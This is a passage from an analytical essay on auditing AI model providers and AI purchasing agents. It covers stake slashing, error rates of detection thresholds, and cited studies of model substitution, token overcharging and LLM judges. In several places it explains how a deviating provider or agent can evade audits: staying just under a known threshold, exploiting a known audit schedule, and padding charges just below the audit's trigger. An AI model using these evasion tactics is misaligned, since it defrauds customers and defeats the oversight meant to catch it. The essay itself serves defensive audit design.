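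The size of the stake matters more. Shang and colleagues put typical stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward per query. With EigenAI's parameters, the expected penalty would then be at least 2 units per query, while cheating saves at most 0.4. A provider would therefore lose money by cheating until repeated slashing had removed most of its stake. The one-round condition is flawed, but the evidence doesn't establish that cheating is currently profitable on these services.

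The same problem could arise with the purchasing agent. Suppose an operator has a stake of 160, the platform takes half of the remaining stake after each accusation, and the operator loses nothing else. With a threshold of 20, the first penalty is 80 and deters gains of up to 43 units per batch. The second penalty is only 40 and deters gains of up to 22.

A simple remedy would be to require operators to either restore the stake after each slash or leave. Shang and colleagues consider removing providers whose stakes fall too low, but their floor is only 1% to 10% of the original stake. In their examples, a provider reaches that floor after 9 to 44 failed audits, by which time it has collected nearly all the gain. A floor at the one-round minimum would remove the provider after the first failed audit.

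### Audits that respond to suspicion

Shang and colleagues propose a combination of three measures. The first raises the audit rate when a provider looks suspicious. The service gives each provider a score based on unusual outputs, changes in response times or lengths, and disagreement with other providers. After each round it updates the score:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × latest signal.

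The audit rate is a base rate plus β times the score. With their suggested base rate of 1% and β of 0.5, a score of 0.2 raises the audit rate to 11%. If the signals stop, the score halves in about 35 rounds at their suggested λ of 0.02. A provider with a high score loses stake only if it also fails an audit, so the higher audit rate only gathers information.

This can greatly reduce routine checking. In one of their examples, responding to suspicion cuts the base audit rate needed to deter cheating from 37% to 14.5%. They also tested the signals on nine pairs of open models, replacing some of a larger model's answers with those of a cheaper substitute. In every pair, the signal rose with the share of replaced answers. However, the prompts followed templates, and the theory assumes that honest providers produce no suspicion on average.

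The second measure makes the slashed fraction depend on reputation. The service slashes 20% of the stake, plus another 30% of the stake multiplied by its estimate of the probability that the provider is a cheat. The estimate starts at 5% for new providers and falls with each clean audit. After a detected cheat it rises to 100%, so later slashes take half the stake. That makes the next penalty larger, but later penalties still shrink as the stake does. At 50%, a stake of 100 loses 50, then 25, then 12.5.

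The third measure, vesting, releases the stake gradually after a provider asks to leave. For 200 rounds, the service can still slash whatever hasn't been released, so a provider can't cheat heavily and withdraw everything before an audit.

The simulations compared this combination with two simpler rules that slash a fixed 40% or 50% of the remaining stake:

| Cheating strategy | Profit with 40% slashing | Profit with 50% slashing | Profit with the combination |
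|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate of cheating | 13.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| Cheat, then leave | 13.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| Cheat while withdrawing the stake | 14.0% | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Cheat on half of all queries | 5.2% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The reported cut of 31% to 54% compares the combination with 40% slashing on the first three strategies. Compared with 50% slashing, the cut is 21% to 35%, and the combination does slightly worse against a provider that cheats on half of its queries. Cheating remained profitable in every row. Shang and colleagues set the base penalty in the combination at only 10% of the stake to see what the other parts could achieve.

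### Steps too cheap to deter

A further set of simulations shows how much that low base penalty matters:

| Base share slashed | Profit from the best constant rate of cheating | Profit from cheating, then leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 15% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 2.9% | −1.2% |
| 30% | 0.0% | −8.8% |
| 50% | 0.0% | −31.4% |

Closer audits and worse reputations didn't make up for a first penalty that was too small. When that penalty was 20%, the level Shang and colleagues attribute to EigenAI, a provider could still profit by cheating at the right rate.

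A platform that responds to an operator's first proven deviation with only a warning has the same weakness. If deviating gains 50 units per batch and registering under a new name costs 10, the operator can keep the gain, accept the warning and re-register. The mild steps should apply while the platform is still unsure. Once it has established a deviation, the sanction has to satisfy the deterrence condition, even for a first offence. The platform might also require new operators to post a larger stake or accept closer inspection, so that an operator loses something by abandoning a bad record.

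### Full slashing when audits make mistakes

Slashing the whole stake removes the profit from cheating. In the simulations, it left strategic cheats 84% to 87% worse off than honest providers. A cheat also loses its future income, because a failed audit ends the relationship. In the earlier example with 1% audits and a discount factor of 0.95, a cheating provider expects to earn the equivalent of 16.8 rewards, compared with 20 for an honest one.

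One faulty audit could destroy an honest provider's entire stake. Shang and colleagues say that one reason services slash only part of a stake is that rounding differences between chips can make honest work fail an audit, but their model assumes that audits are always correct. They refer readers to an appendix for noisy audits, but it gives no false accusation rate and does not calculate what mistakes would cost.

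Suppose 0.1% of audits of honest work wrongly find a deviation, and the service audits 1% of queries. An honest provider that answers a million queries will face about 10,000 audits and 10 false findings. If each finding takes 20% of the remaining stake and the provider never adds to it, about 11% of the original stake will be left. With full slashing, the provider would lose its whole stake after about 100,000 queries on average.

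Full slashing doesn't have to take more money at each failed audit, though. Taking all of a 25-unit stake gives the same expected penalty per query as taking 20% of a 125-unit stake. The main difference is that full slashing puts the provider out of the market. If the service let the provider return by posting another 25 units, a false finding would still cost an honest provider 25 units, and the penalty for cheating wouldn't shrink. Full slashing is most dangerous when the stake is far larger than deterrence requires or when the provider can't return.

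### Counting the same evidence twice

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for problems from the decision to punish by using two kinds of check. In a light audit, a small random group of verifiers reruns a query. They can report a mismatch but can't slash anyone's stake. In a full challenge, a larger committee, chosen in proportion to members' stakes, reruns the query in secure hardware and votes on whether the output matches the provider's exactly.

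The committee can slash the provider's stake, and it does its own rerun, so the light audit's finding doesn't count towards the verdict. The provider keeps its stake only if at least two-thirds of the committee confirm its output. If 60% confirm it, the provider is slashed under the rule as written, even though most verifiers agreed with it. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of all verifier stake is honest and that honest reruns always match, but a sampled committee could still fall short of two-thirds by chance.

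The second check on a purchasing agent must use new orders. Suppose the platform inspects agents with at least 16 affiliated orders, draws another 100 orders, and accuses if at least 17 of those are affiliated. It will accuse 0.08% of honest operators and 70% of deviating ones. A single review with a threshold of 21 has the same false accusation rate but catches 44% of deviating operators. The two-stage check requires examining twice as many orders for about 8% of agents.

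Automatic escalation can lose this advantage. Suppose an agent has 17 affiliated orders, which raises the probability of deviation from 5% to 28%, and the platform restricts it. If the next reviewer treats the restriction as a separate reason for suspicion and multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio again, the probability rises to 74%. A third reviewer who does the same reaches 96% and excludes the operator. Three separate batches with 17 affiliated orders each would justify 96%, but all three decisions relied on the same 17 orders.

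Counting strikes is a related mistake because it ignores the weeks without one. Suppose the platform reviews 100 orders a week, restricts an agent at 17 affiliated orders and excludes the operator after two restrictions in a year. An honest agent reaches 17 in about 2% of weeks, so the platform would exclude 29% of honest operators within a year. The running likelihood ratio avoids this because ordinary weeks offset unlucky ones.

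### A way back down

Shang and colleagues propose a mechanism in which the suspicion score falls over time, but a provider's reputation never recovers from a failed audit, even if the finding was false. Their formula treats a failed audit as certain proof of cheating, and once the estimated probability of cheating is 100%, no number of clean audits can lower it. If the formula included even a small chance of error, clean audits could gradually restore an honest provider's reputation.

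*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that does let honest auditors of language models' reasoning rebuild their reputations after mistakes. An auditor's reputation moves towards 1 after a correct vote and towards 0 after a wrong one. A wrong vote can lose the auditor part of its stake, with a probability that rises from 20% at the best reputation to 50% at the worst. In the paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 units and each loss of stake is 8 units, so an honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time still earns at least 3 units per vote on average.

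In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system called AULA that would register each agent to a responsible person and check its actions against legal terms before it acts. After a verified breach, each trading partner would narrow the agent's permissions in proportion to the breach, then restore them once the operator had provided a remedy.

Blycha and colleagues take the idea for this rule from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of a hunting band in central Africa's Ituri forest. A hunter named Cephu placed his net in front of everyone else's. The band took back the meat and refused to speak to him for several hours, but he rejoined the singing that night. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse Turnbull of idealising the band. They have not tested the rule, but offer it as a hypothesis to test in simulations, which would also examine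 how often agents make false or collusive reports.

Narrowing an agent's permissions after a verified breach matches the sanction to the seriousness of the breach. AULA would also narrow them when the agent departed from its usual behaviour but had not yet broken any term, which is a response to uncertain evidence. Blycha and colleagues recognise that a mistaken restriction could make an operator break its contracts, so they would let the parties limit such restrictions in advance. They name a procedure for reinstatement but leave its details to a later paper. Those details should stop trading partners from treating each other's restrictions as further evidence, because if ten partners narrow an agent's standing after one verified breach, there is still only one finding against it.

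The platform can also use the loss table to decide when to ease a sanction based on suspicion. An honest agent restricted at 17 affiliated orders would need about 37 more orders on average for its posterior to fall from 28% to 9%. A deviating agent would need about 66 more to reach the 88% required for an accusation. The platform should lift the restriction at a lower posterior than the 24% that justified it. Otherwise an agent near the boundary would keep moving in and out of restriction, because a single affiliated order doubles the odds.

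Later good behaviour doesn't undo an established deviation, so it shouldn't by itself end the penalty. The platform could end the penalty after a fixed period, or once the operator has repaid customers and corrected the agent. It might then return the agent's permissions but keep the finding as evidence of how the agent may behave in future.

Restoration also depends on what the restriction lets the platform observe. If the agent is banned from choosing the affiliated supplier, the platform can't learn from later orders whether the agent still favours that supplier. The platform could have the agent record its choice before a person approves or changes it. Each recorded choice would count as evidence, even when the customer's order goes to another supplier.

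## Checking that a threshold delivers its promised error rates

With a threshold of 20 affiliated orders, the platform falsely accuses 0.2% of honest agents only if every honest agent picks the affiliated supplier in 10% of orders and no order affects the next. Suppose the honest rate averages 10% but varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The false accusation rate is then about 0.9%. The platform would need a threshold of 23 to bring it back below 0.2%, which would cut the detection rate from 54% to about 26%. The platform has to review agents whose behaviour it already knows to find such a problem before it harms operators.

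### Setting up the test

Before running the test, the platform should write down the threshold, how it will count orders, and how many false accusations would make the threshold fail. Otherwise it may try several rules and keep the one that did best by chance. If ten unrelated rules each accuse 0.2% of honest agents, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them accuses no one in 1,500 honest reviews.

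The platform then needs to run honest agents under every condition that the claimed policy allows, including busy seasons, shortages at rival suppliers and different model versions. It also needs to run agents it has told to deviate by different amounts. At a threshold of 20, it should catch about 1.5% of agents that pick the affiliate in 12% of orders, 11% of those that pick it in 15%, and 54% of those that pick it in 20%. With 400 runs of agents told to pick the affiliate in 20% of orders, it can measure their detection rate to within about five percentage points.

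Each honest condition needs its own false accusation rate, because an average can hide a high rate in one condition. Suppose 5% of honest batches come from periods when a rival is out of stock, and honest agents pick the affiliate 15% of the time during those periods. The false accusation rate is 0.7% overall, but 10.7% for operators during a shortage.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they tested whether coding services run the models they advertise. They served one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, for example with reasoning switched off. When they compared each service only with the default configuration, they accused honest services in 68.6% of audits. When they accused a service only if none of the nine configurations could explain the evidence, the rate fell to 1.4%.

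In tests on three models, using only evidence from the coding tasks, the first method's average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audits grew from one batch of tasks to four. The rate rose because a larger audit gives clearer evidence that a service differs from the default, even when the difference is permitted. Loosening the tolerance didn't solve the problem. When the tolerance was wide enough to pass every permitted configuration, the method flagged only 26.3% of audits of substitute models.

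### How many honest runs a claim needs

If the true false accusation rate is f, the chance of no accusations in n independent honest reviews is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

| Honest reviews without an accusation | False accusation rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
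| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A threshold that meets its promised error rate can still fail this test. At 20 affiliated orders the true rate is 0.198%, so the platform should expect about three accusations in 1,500 honest reviews and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. To pass reliably, the platform should claim a somewhat higher rate than it expects and allow for a few accusations. For example, up to 12 accusations in 5,000 honest reviews would support a claim of 0.4%, and a threshold of 20 orders would pass that test about 80% of the time.

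The reviews also have to be independent. If 1,500 clean reviews come from only 15 operators, and false accusations depend on something peculiar to an operator's business, the platform has effectively tested only 15 cases. It can be confident only that fewer than about 18% of operators have the problem.

Very large samples can mislead for the same reason. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a provider ran the promised model. In tests on five models, the system rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of computation. Even if those blocks were independent, a proof that checks 315 blocks could still reject up to about 0.05% of honest responses, compared with Song's target of about one in a million.

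### Honest variation can hide small deviations

*DiFR* (November 2025) is a method for checking that a provider ran the model it claims. It recomputes each token with the same random seed and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the one the verifier would have chosen. It then averages these scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is too high.

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest settings used two types of graphics processor, one or four processors at a time, and two software packages. The altered settings stored the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, stored its working memory in 8 bits, raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. The experiments generated about a million tokens in each setting.

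With a false accusation rate of at most 1%, the test caught large changes to the two smaller models, such as 4-bit weights, within 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Honest results from Qwen3-30B-A3B varied more across hardware. When the verifier pooled the honest results from both types of processor, it could not reliably detect the temperature change or a bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. It caught both within a few thousand tokens when its setup matched the provider's.

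The purchasing agent has the same problem. To limit false accusations to 0.2% even during a rival's shortage, a single threshold would have to be 27 affiliated orders, which would catch only about 6% of agents that pick the affiliate 20% of the time. If the platform can verify shortages, it should use a separate threshold for them and keep the threshold of 20 orders for normal trading.

Users must also decide which differences from the reference are acceptable, as *DiFR* notes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the honest software packages differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, so *DiFR* leaves that package out of the main pool.

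A weakness of *DiFR* is that it splits tokens at random between calibration and testing, so tokens from one response can end up in both halves. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another method for auditing model providers, calibrates its thresholds on 200 prompts from each dataset and tests on the rest. A platform should similarly keep all of an operator's orders in the same half.

### When a test is too cautious

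A test can also accuse far fewer honest operators than its limit allows. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, October 2025) proposes an audit of providers that charge by the token. Such a provider can overcharge without changing a word of the response, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. "Morocco", for example, might be one token or three.

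Their auditor has access to the model's token probabilities and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each response. It keeps a running value that starts at 1, and after each response multiplies it by

1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens),

where λ sets how strongly each response counts. For an honest provider the difference averages zero, so the running value is an e-value. Accusing when it exceeds 20 limits the false accusation rate to 5%. Artola Velasco and colleagues chose λ using 400 honest responses to separate prompts.

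Artola Velasco and colleagues audited three simulated honest providers 150 times each, for up to 100 responses per audit, and accused none of them. This supports a false accusation rate below 2% for each provider, or below 0.7% if the three can be pooled. They suggest that the inequality behind the 5% limit is conservative. The short audits may also have lowered the rate, because the limit covers audits of any length. Dishonest providers that split up to three tokens per response were caught within about 70 responses.

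Leaving part of the 5% unused means missing more deviating agents. Suppose a platform reviews 100 orders once and accuses an agent when the likelihood ratio is at least 20. This also guarantees a false accusation rate of at most 5%, but it requires 19 affiliated orders, which gives a true false accusation rate of 0.46%. The exact binomial calculation shows that a threshold of 16 affiliated orders would stay within the 5% limit. With a threshold of 19, the platform misses 36% of deviating agents instead of 13%.

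Whether this matters depends on the prior probability that an agent deviates. If half of all agents deviate, and a false accusation costs 200 and a missed deviation 100, the expected cost per review is 18.6 at a threshold of 19 and 10.4 at 16. If only 5% deviate, the cautious threshold of 19 has a much lower expected cost, as calculated earlier. The platform should choose its error rate from the costs, then calculate the threshold that produces it.

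### Using a language model as the judge

A platform might ask a language model to read an operator's records and decide whether the operator is honest. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, September 2026) tested models on a simpler version of this task. In its game, one of two options pays a point, and a reporter announces the result of each round. After round 4, the payouts may swap, and the reporter may start announcing the opposite of every result. The model then sees one verified record of a later round, which gives both the true result and what the reporter announced. Because a reporter that starts lying never stops, this record shows whether the reporter is honest.

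| Model | Liars caught | Honest reporters cleared, payouts unchanged | Honest reporters cleared, payouts swapped | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 84% | 76% | 13.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 62% | 42% | 48.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% | 36.3 points |

The figures for swapped payouts are less reliable for the two larger models, which sometimes answered wrongly even when the prompt stated the answer. Those errors don't explain the 62% for Qwen2.5 72B. With unchanged payouts, that model was always right when the prompt stated the answer, but it called 38% of honest reporters liars when it had to infer the answer from the record. These models are old and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so newer models that reason might do better.

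A verdict of "lying" from these models is weak evidence. Qwen2.5 72B gave it for every liar but also for 48% of honest reporters, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.1. At a 5% prior, the verdict raises the probability of lying to only 10%. For Qwen2.5 32B, the ratio is about 4.7 and the probability rises to 20%. A verdict of "honest" is much more informative, since Qwen2.5 72B never called a liar honest.

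To turn a verdict into a posterior, the platform has to measure how often the model accuses known honest and known deviating operators. It should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because irrelevant details affected the results. The Qwen models cleared 24 to 35 percentage points fewer honest reporters when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama cleared 21 to 32 points fewer when the letter for "honest" came later in the list of possible letters.

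Even a calibrated model would add little to a count of orders. A log with 18 affiliated orders is compatible with both policies, and a short program can calculate its likelihood ratio exactly. Nik Khah's record, by contrast, proved whether the reporter was lying.

### How operators adapt to a known threshold

Planted deviations show how well a threshold catches agents that ignore it. An operator that knows the threshold can choose a smaller deviation. Suppose each extra affiliated order earns the operator 10 units and an accusation costs it 200:

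| Share of orders to the affiliate | Extra affiliated orders in 100 | Chance of accusation at a threshold of 20 | Expected gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.2% | −0.4 |
| 13% | 3 | 3.2% | 23.6 |
| 15% | 5 | 10.7% | 28.7 |
| 20% | 10 | 54.0% | −8.0 |

The threshold deters a 20% policy but makes 15% the most profitable of these choices. With repeated reviews, a 13% agent also does more damage than a 20% agent before its first accusation. It lasts about 31 reviews and places 94 extra affiliated orders, compared with about 19 for the 20% agent.

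Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch 32% of agents with a 13% affiliated-order rate in each review, but it would also accuse 7.3% of honest agents. Combining evidence from successive reviews works better. For an agent with a 13% rate, a running likelihood ratio built for that rate would take about 1,000 orders to reach 100, by which time the agent would have placed only 30 extra affiliated orders. A ratio built for a 20% rate would tend to fall for the same agent, so the average of ratios described earlier has to include ratios built for small deviations.

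Providers can similarly make a model substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the replies. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested a method for detecting an intermediary that secretly replaces a model's replies with another model's. After eight turns of conversation, the method caught every intermediary that replaced all of the later replies, about 78% of those that replaced half, and about 35% of those that replaced a quarter.

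*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, September 2026) considers a provider that can calculate exactly what the auditor will conclude. The provider has a model answer the same question several times, returns the most common answer and charges for every attempt. It commits to a rule for when to stop and shows the customer all the answers in order.

Suppose the rule is to stop once any answer has appeared twice, and the model produces A, B, A. A dishonest provider generates one more answer, C, and reports A, B, C, A. Every answer now looks necessary, but the customer pays for four instead of three.

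The auditor in this study knows how likely the model is to give each answer and exactly how the provider cheats. It accuses the provider when the reported sequence is at least ten times as probable under cheating as under honest reporting, which limits the false accusation rate to 10%. The provider computes the same ratio and stops adding answers before the ratio reaches ten, so the audit never catches it.

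In simulations that drew on answers three models had already generated, the models averaged 70 to 101 extra answers per problem on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The medians were only 3 to 5, so a small number of problems accounted for most of the overcharging. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the averages were 3 to 14 and the medians were zero.

Qiu and colleagues call this the best possible audit, but the cutoff of ten is cautious, and an exact cutoff might be lower. A lower cutoff would probably make little difference, because the amount of overcharging in the worst tenth of cases barely changed when they varied the permitted false accusation rate. The audit's main weakness is that it judges each sequence separately. Qiu and colleagues suggest combining evidence from many questions, which would limit how often a provider could overcharge.

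### Should the platform publish its threshold?

Keeping the threshold secret seems an obvious defence against such behaviour. If operators believe the threshold is equally likely to be 16 or 20, and the gains and penalty are the same as before, the most an operator can expect to gain from deviating falls from 28.7 units to about 4.4.

If the platform never uses 16, operators will find out when agents with 17 affiliated orders are not accused. If it uses 16 half the time, it will accuse 2.1% of honest agents. A published threshold of 17 has the same false accusation rate and leaves operators with an expected gain of at most about 2.5 units. The benefit of the secret rule therefore comes from accusing at lower counts, which the platform could also do with a published threshold.

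Secrecy can also cause mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, as applicants for credit might. When the rule is secret, people still try to learn it and game it. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction errors between a secret rule and a public one, and gives a condition under which the secret rule makes more errors. An honest operator that doesn't know the threshold might also avoid the affiliate unnecessarily.

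The platform should still conceal which orders it will review. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, while an auditor checks some of the reports. If the firm knew the schedule, it could overstate the figure by five percentage points in the unaudited rounds and show no error in the audited ones. It could not do this when the auditor used a random schedule and kept it private.

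The platform should also fix the number of orders in a review. In the same simulations, a firm could hide an overstatement by basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. For a true figure of about 40%, the smaller sample widens the margin of error from 3 to nearly 10 percentage points, so an overstatement of 5 points would fall within it.

Neither precaution helps against a steady 13% policy. A published threshold always leaves room for deviations just below it, and reducing that room costs money. By default, Song's system accepts a provider that skips just under half of the computation in every response. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples per proof from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

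### Signs of a bad threshold in use

Testing can't cover every condition that honest operators will meet, so the platform also has to monitor how its accusations turn out. At a threshold of 20 and a 5% prior, about 6.5% of accusations should be false. If every accused operator appeals and accurate appeals reverse 30% of accusations, the false accusation rate is about 1.2%, six times the promised figure. In that case, the platform should suspend sanctions, find out which assumption failed and set a new threshold using fresh honest runs. A low number of reversals is weak evidence that the threshold works if appeals are expensive or operators don't receive the notices.

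Sometimes the false accusations come mostly from one kind of business. If shipping accounts for 10% of honest reviews but six of ten reversed accusations, the chance of getting six or more by luck is about 0.015%. Raising the threshold for everyone would protect the shipping agents but miss more deviations elsewhere. The platform should instead have operators state a separate rate for shipping and test a threshold for it.

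Departures are harder to interpret, because a good threshold should drive out some deviating operators. The platform can check the past orders of the operators that left. If their agents picked the affiliate about 10% of the time, the platform is probably losing honest operators. It should ask them why they left and compare their margins with the expected cost of a false accusation. If that cost is the reason, the platform can raise the threshold or make accusations less damaging by hearing the operator's reply before imposing a sanction.

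Having no accusations is also suspicious. Even if every agent were honest, a threshold of 20 should produce about six accusations in 3,000 reviews, and the chance of none is only about 0.3%. The platform should send planted 20% agents through the live system. If it catches far fewer than 54% of them, it needs to repair the logging or counting. If it catches the expected share, it should look at ordinary agents' counts. Many counts of 18 or 19 and none of 20 would suggest that operators know which orders will be reviewed, in which case the platform should change how it draws the sample.
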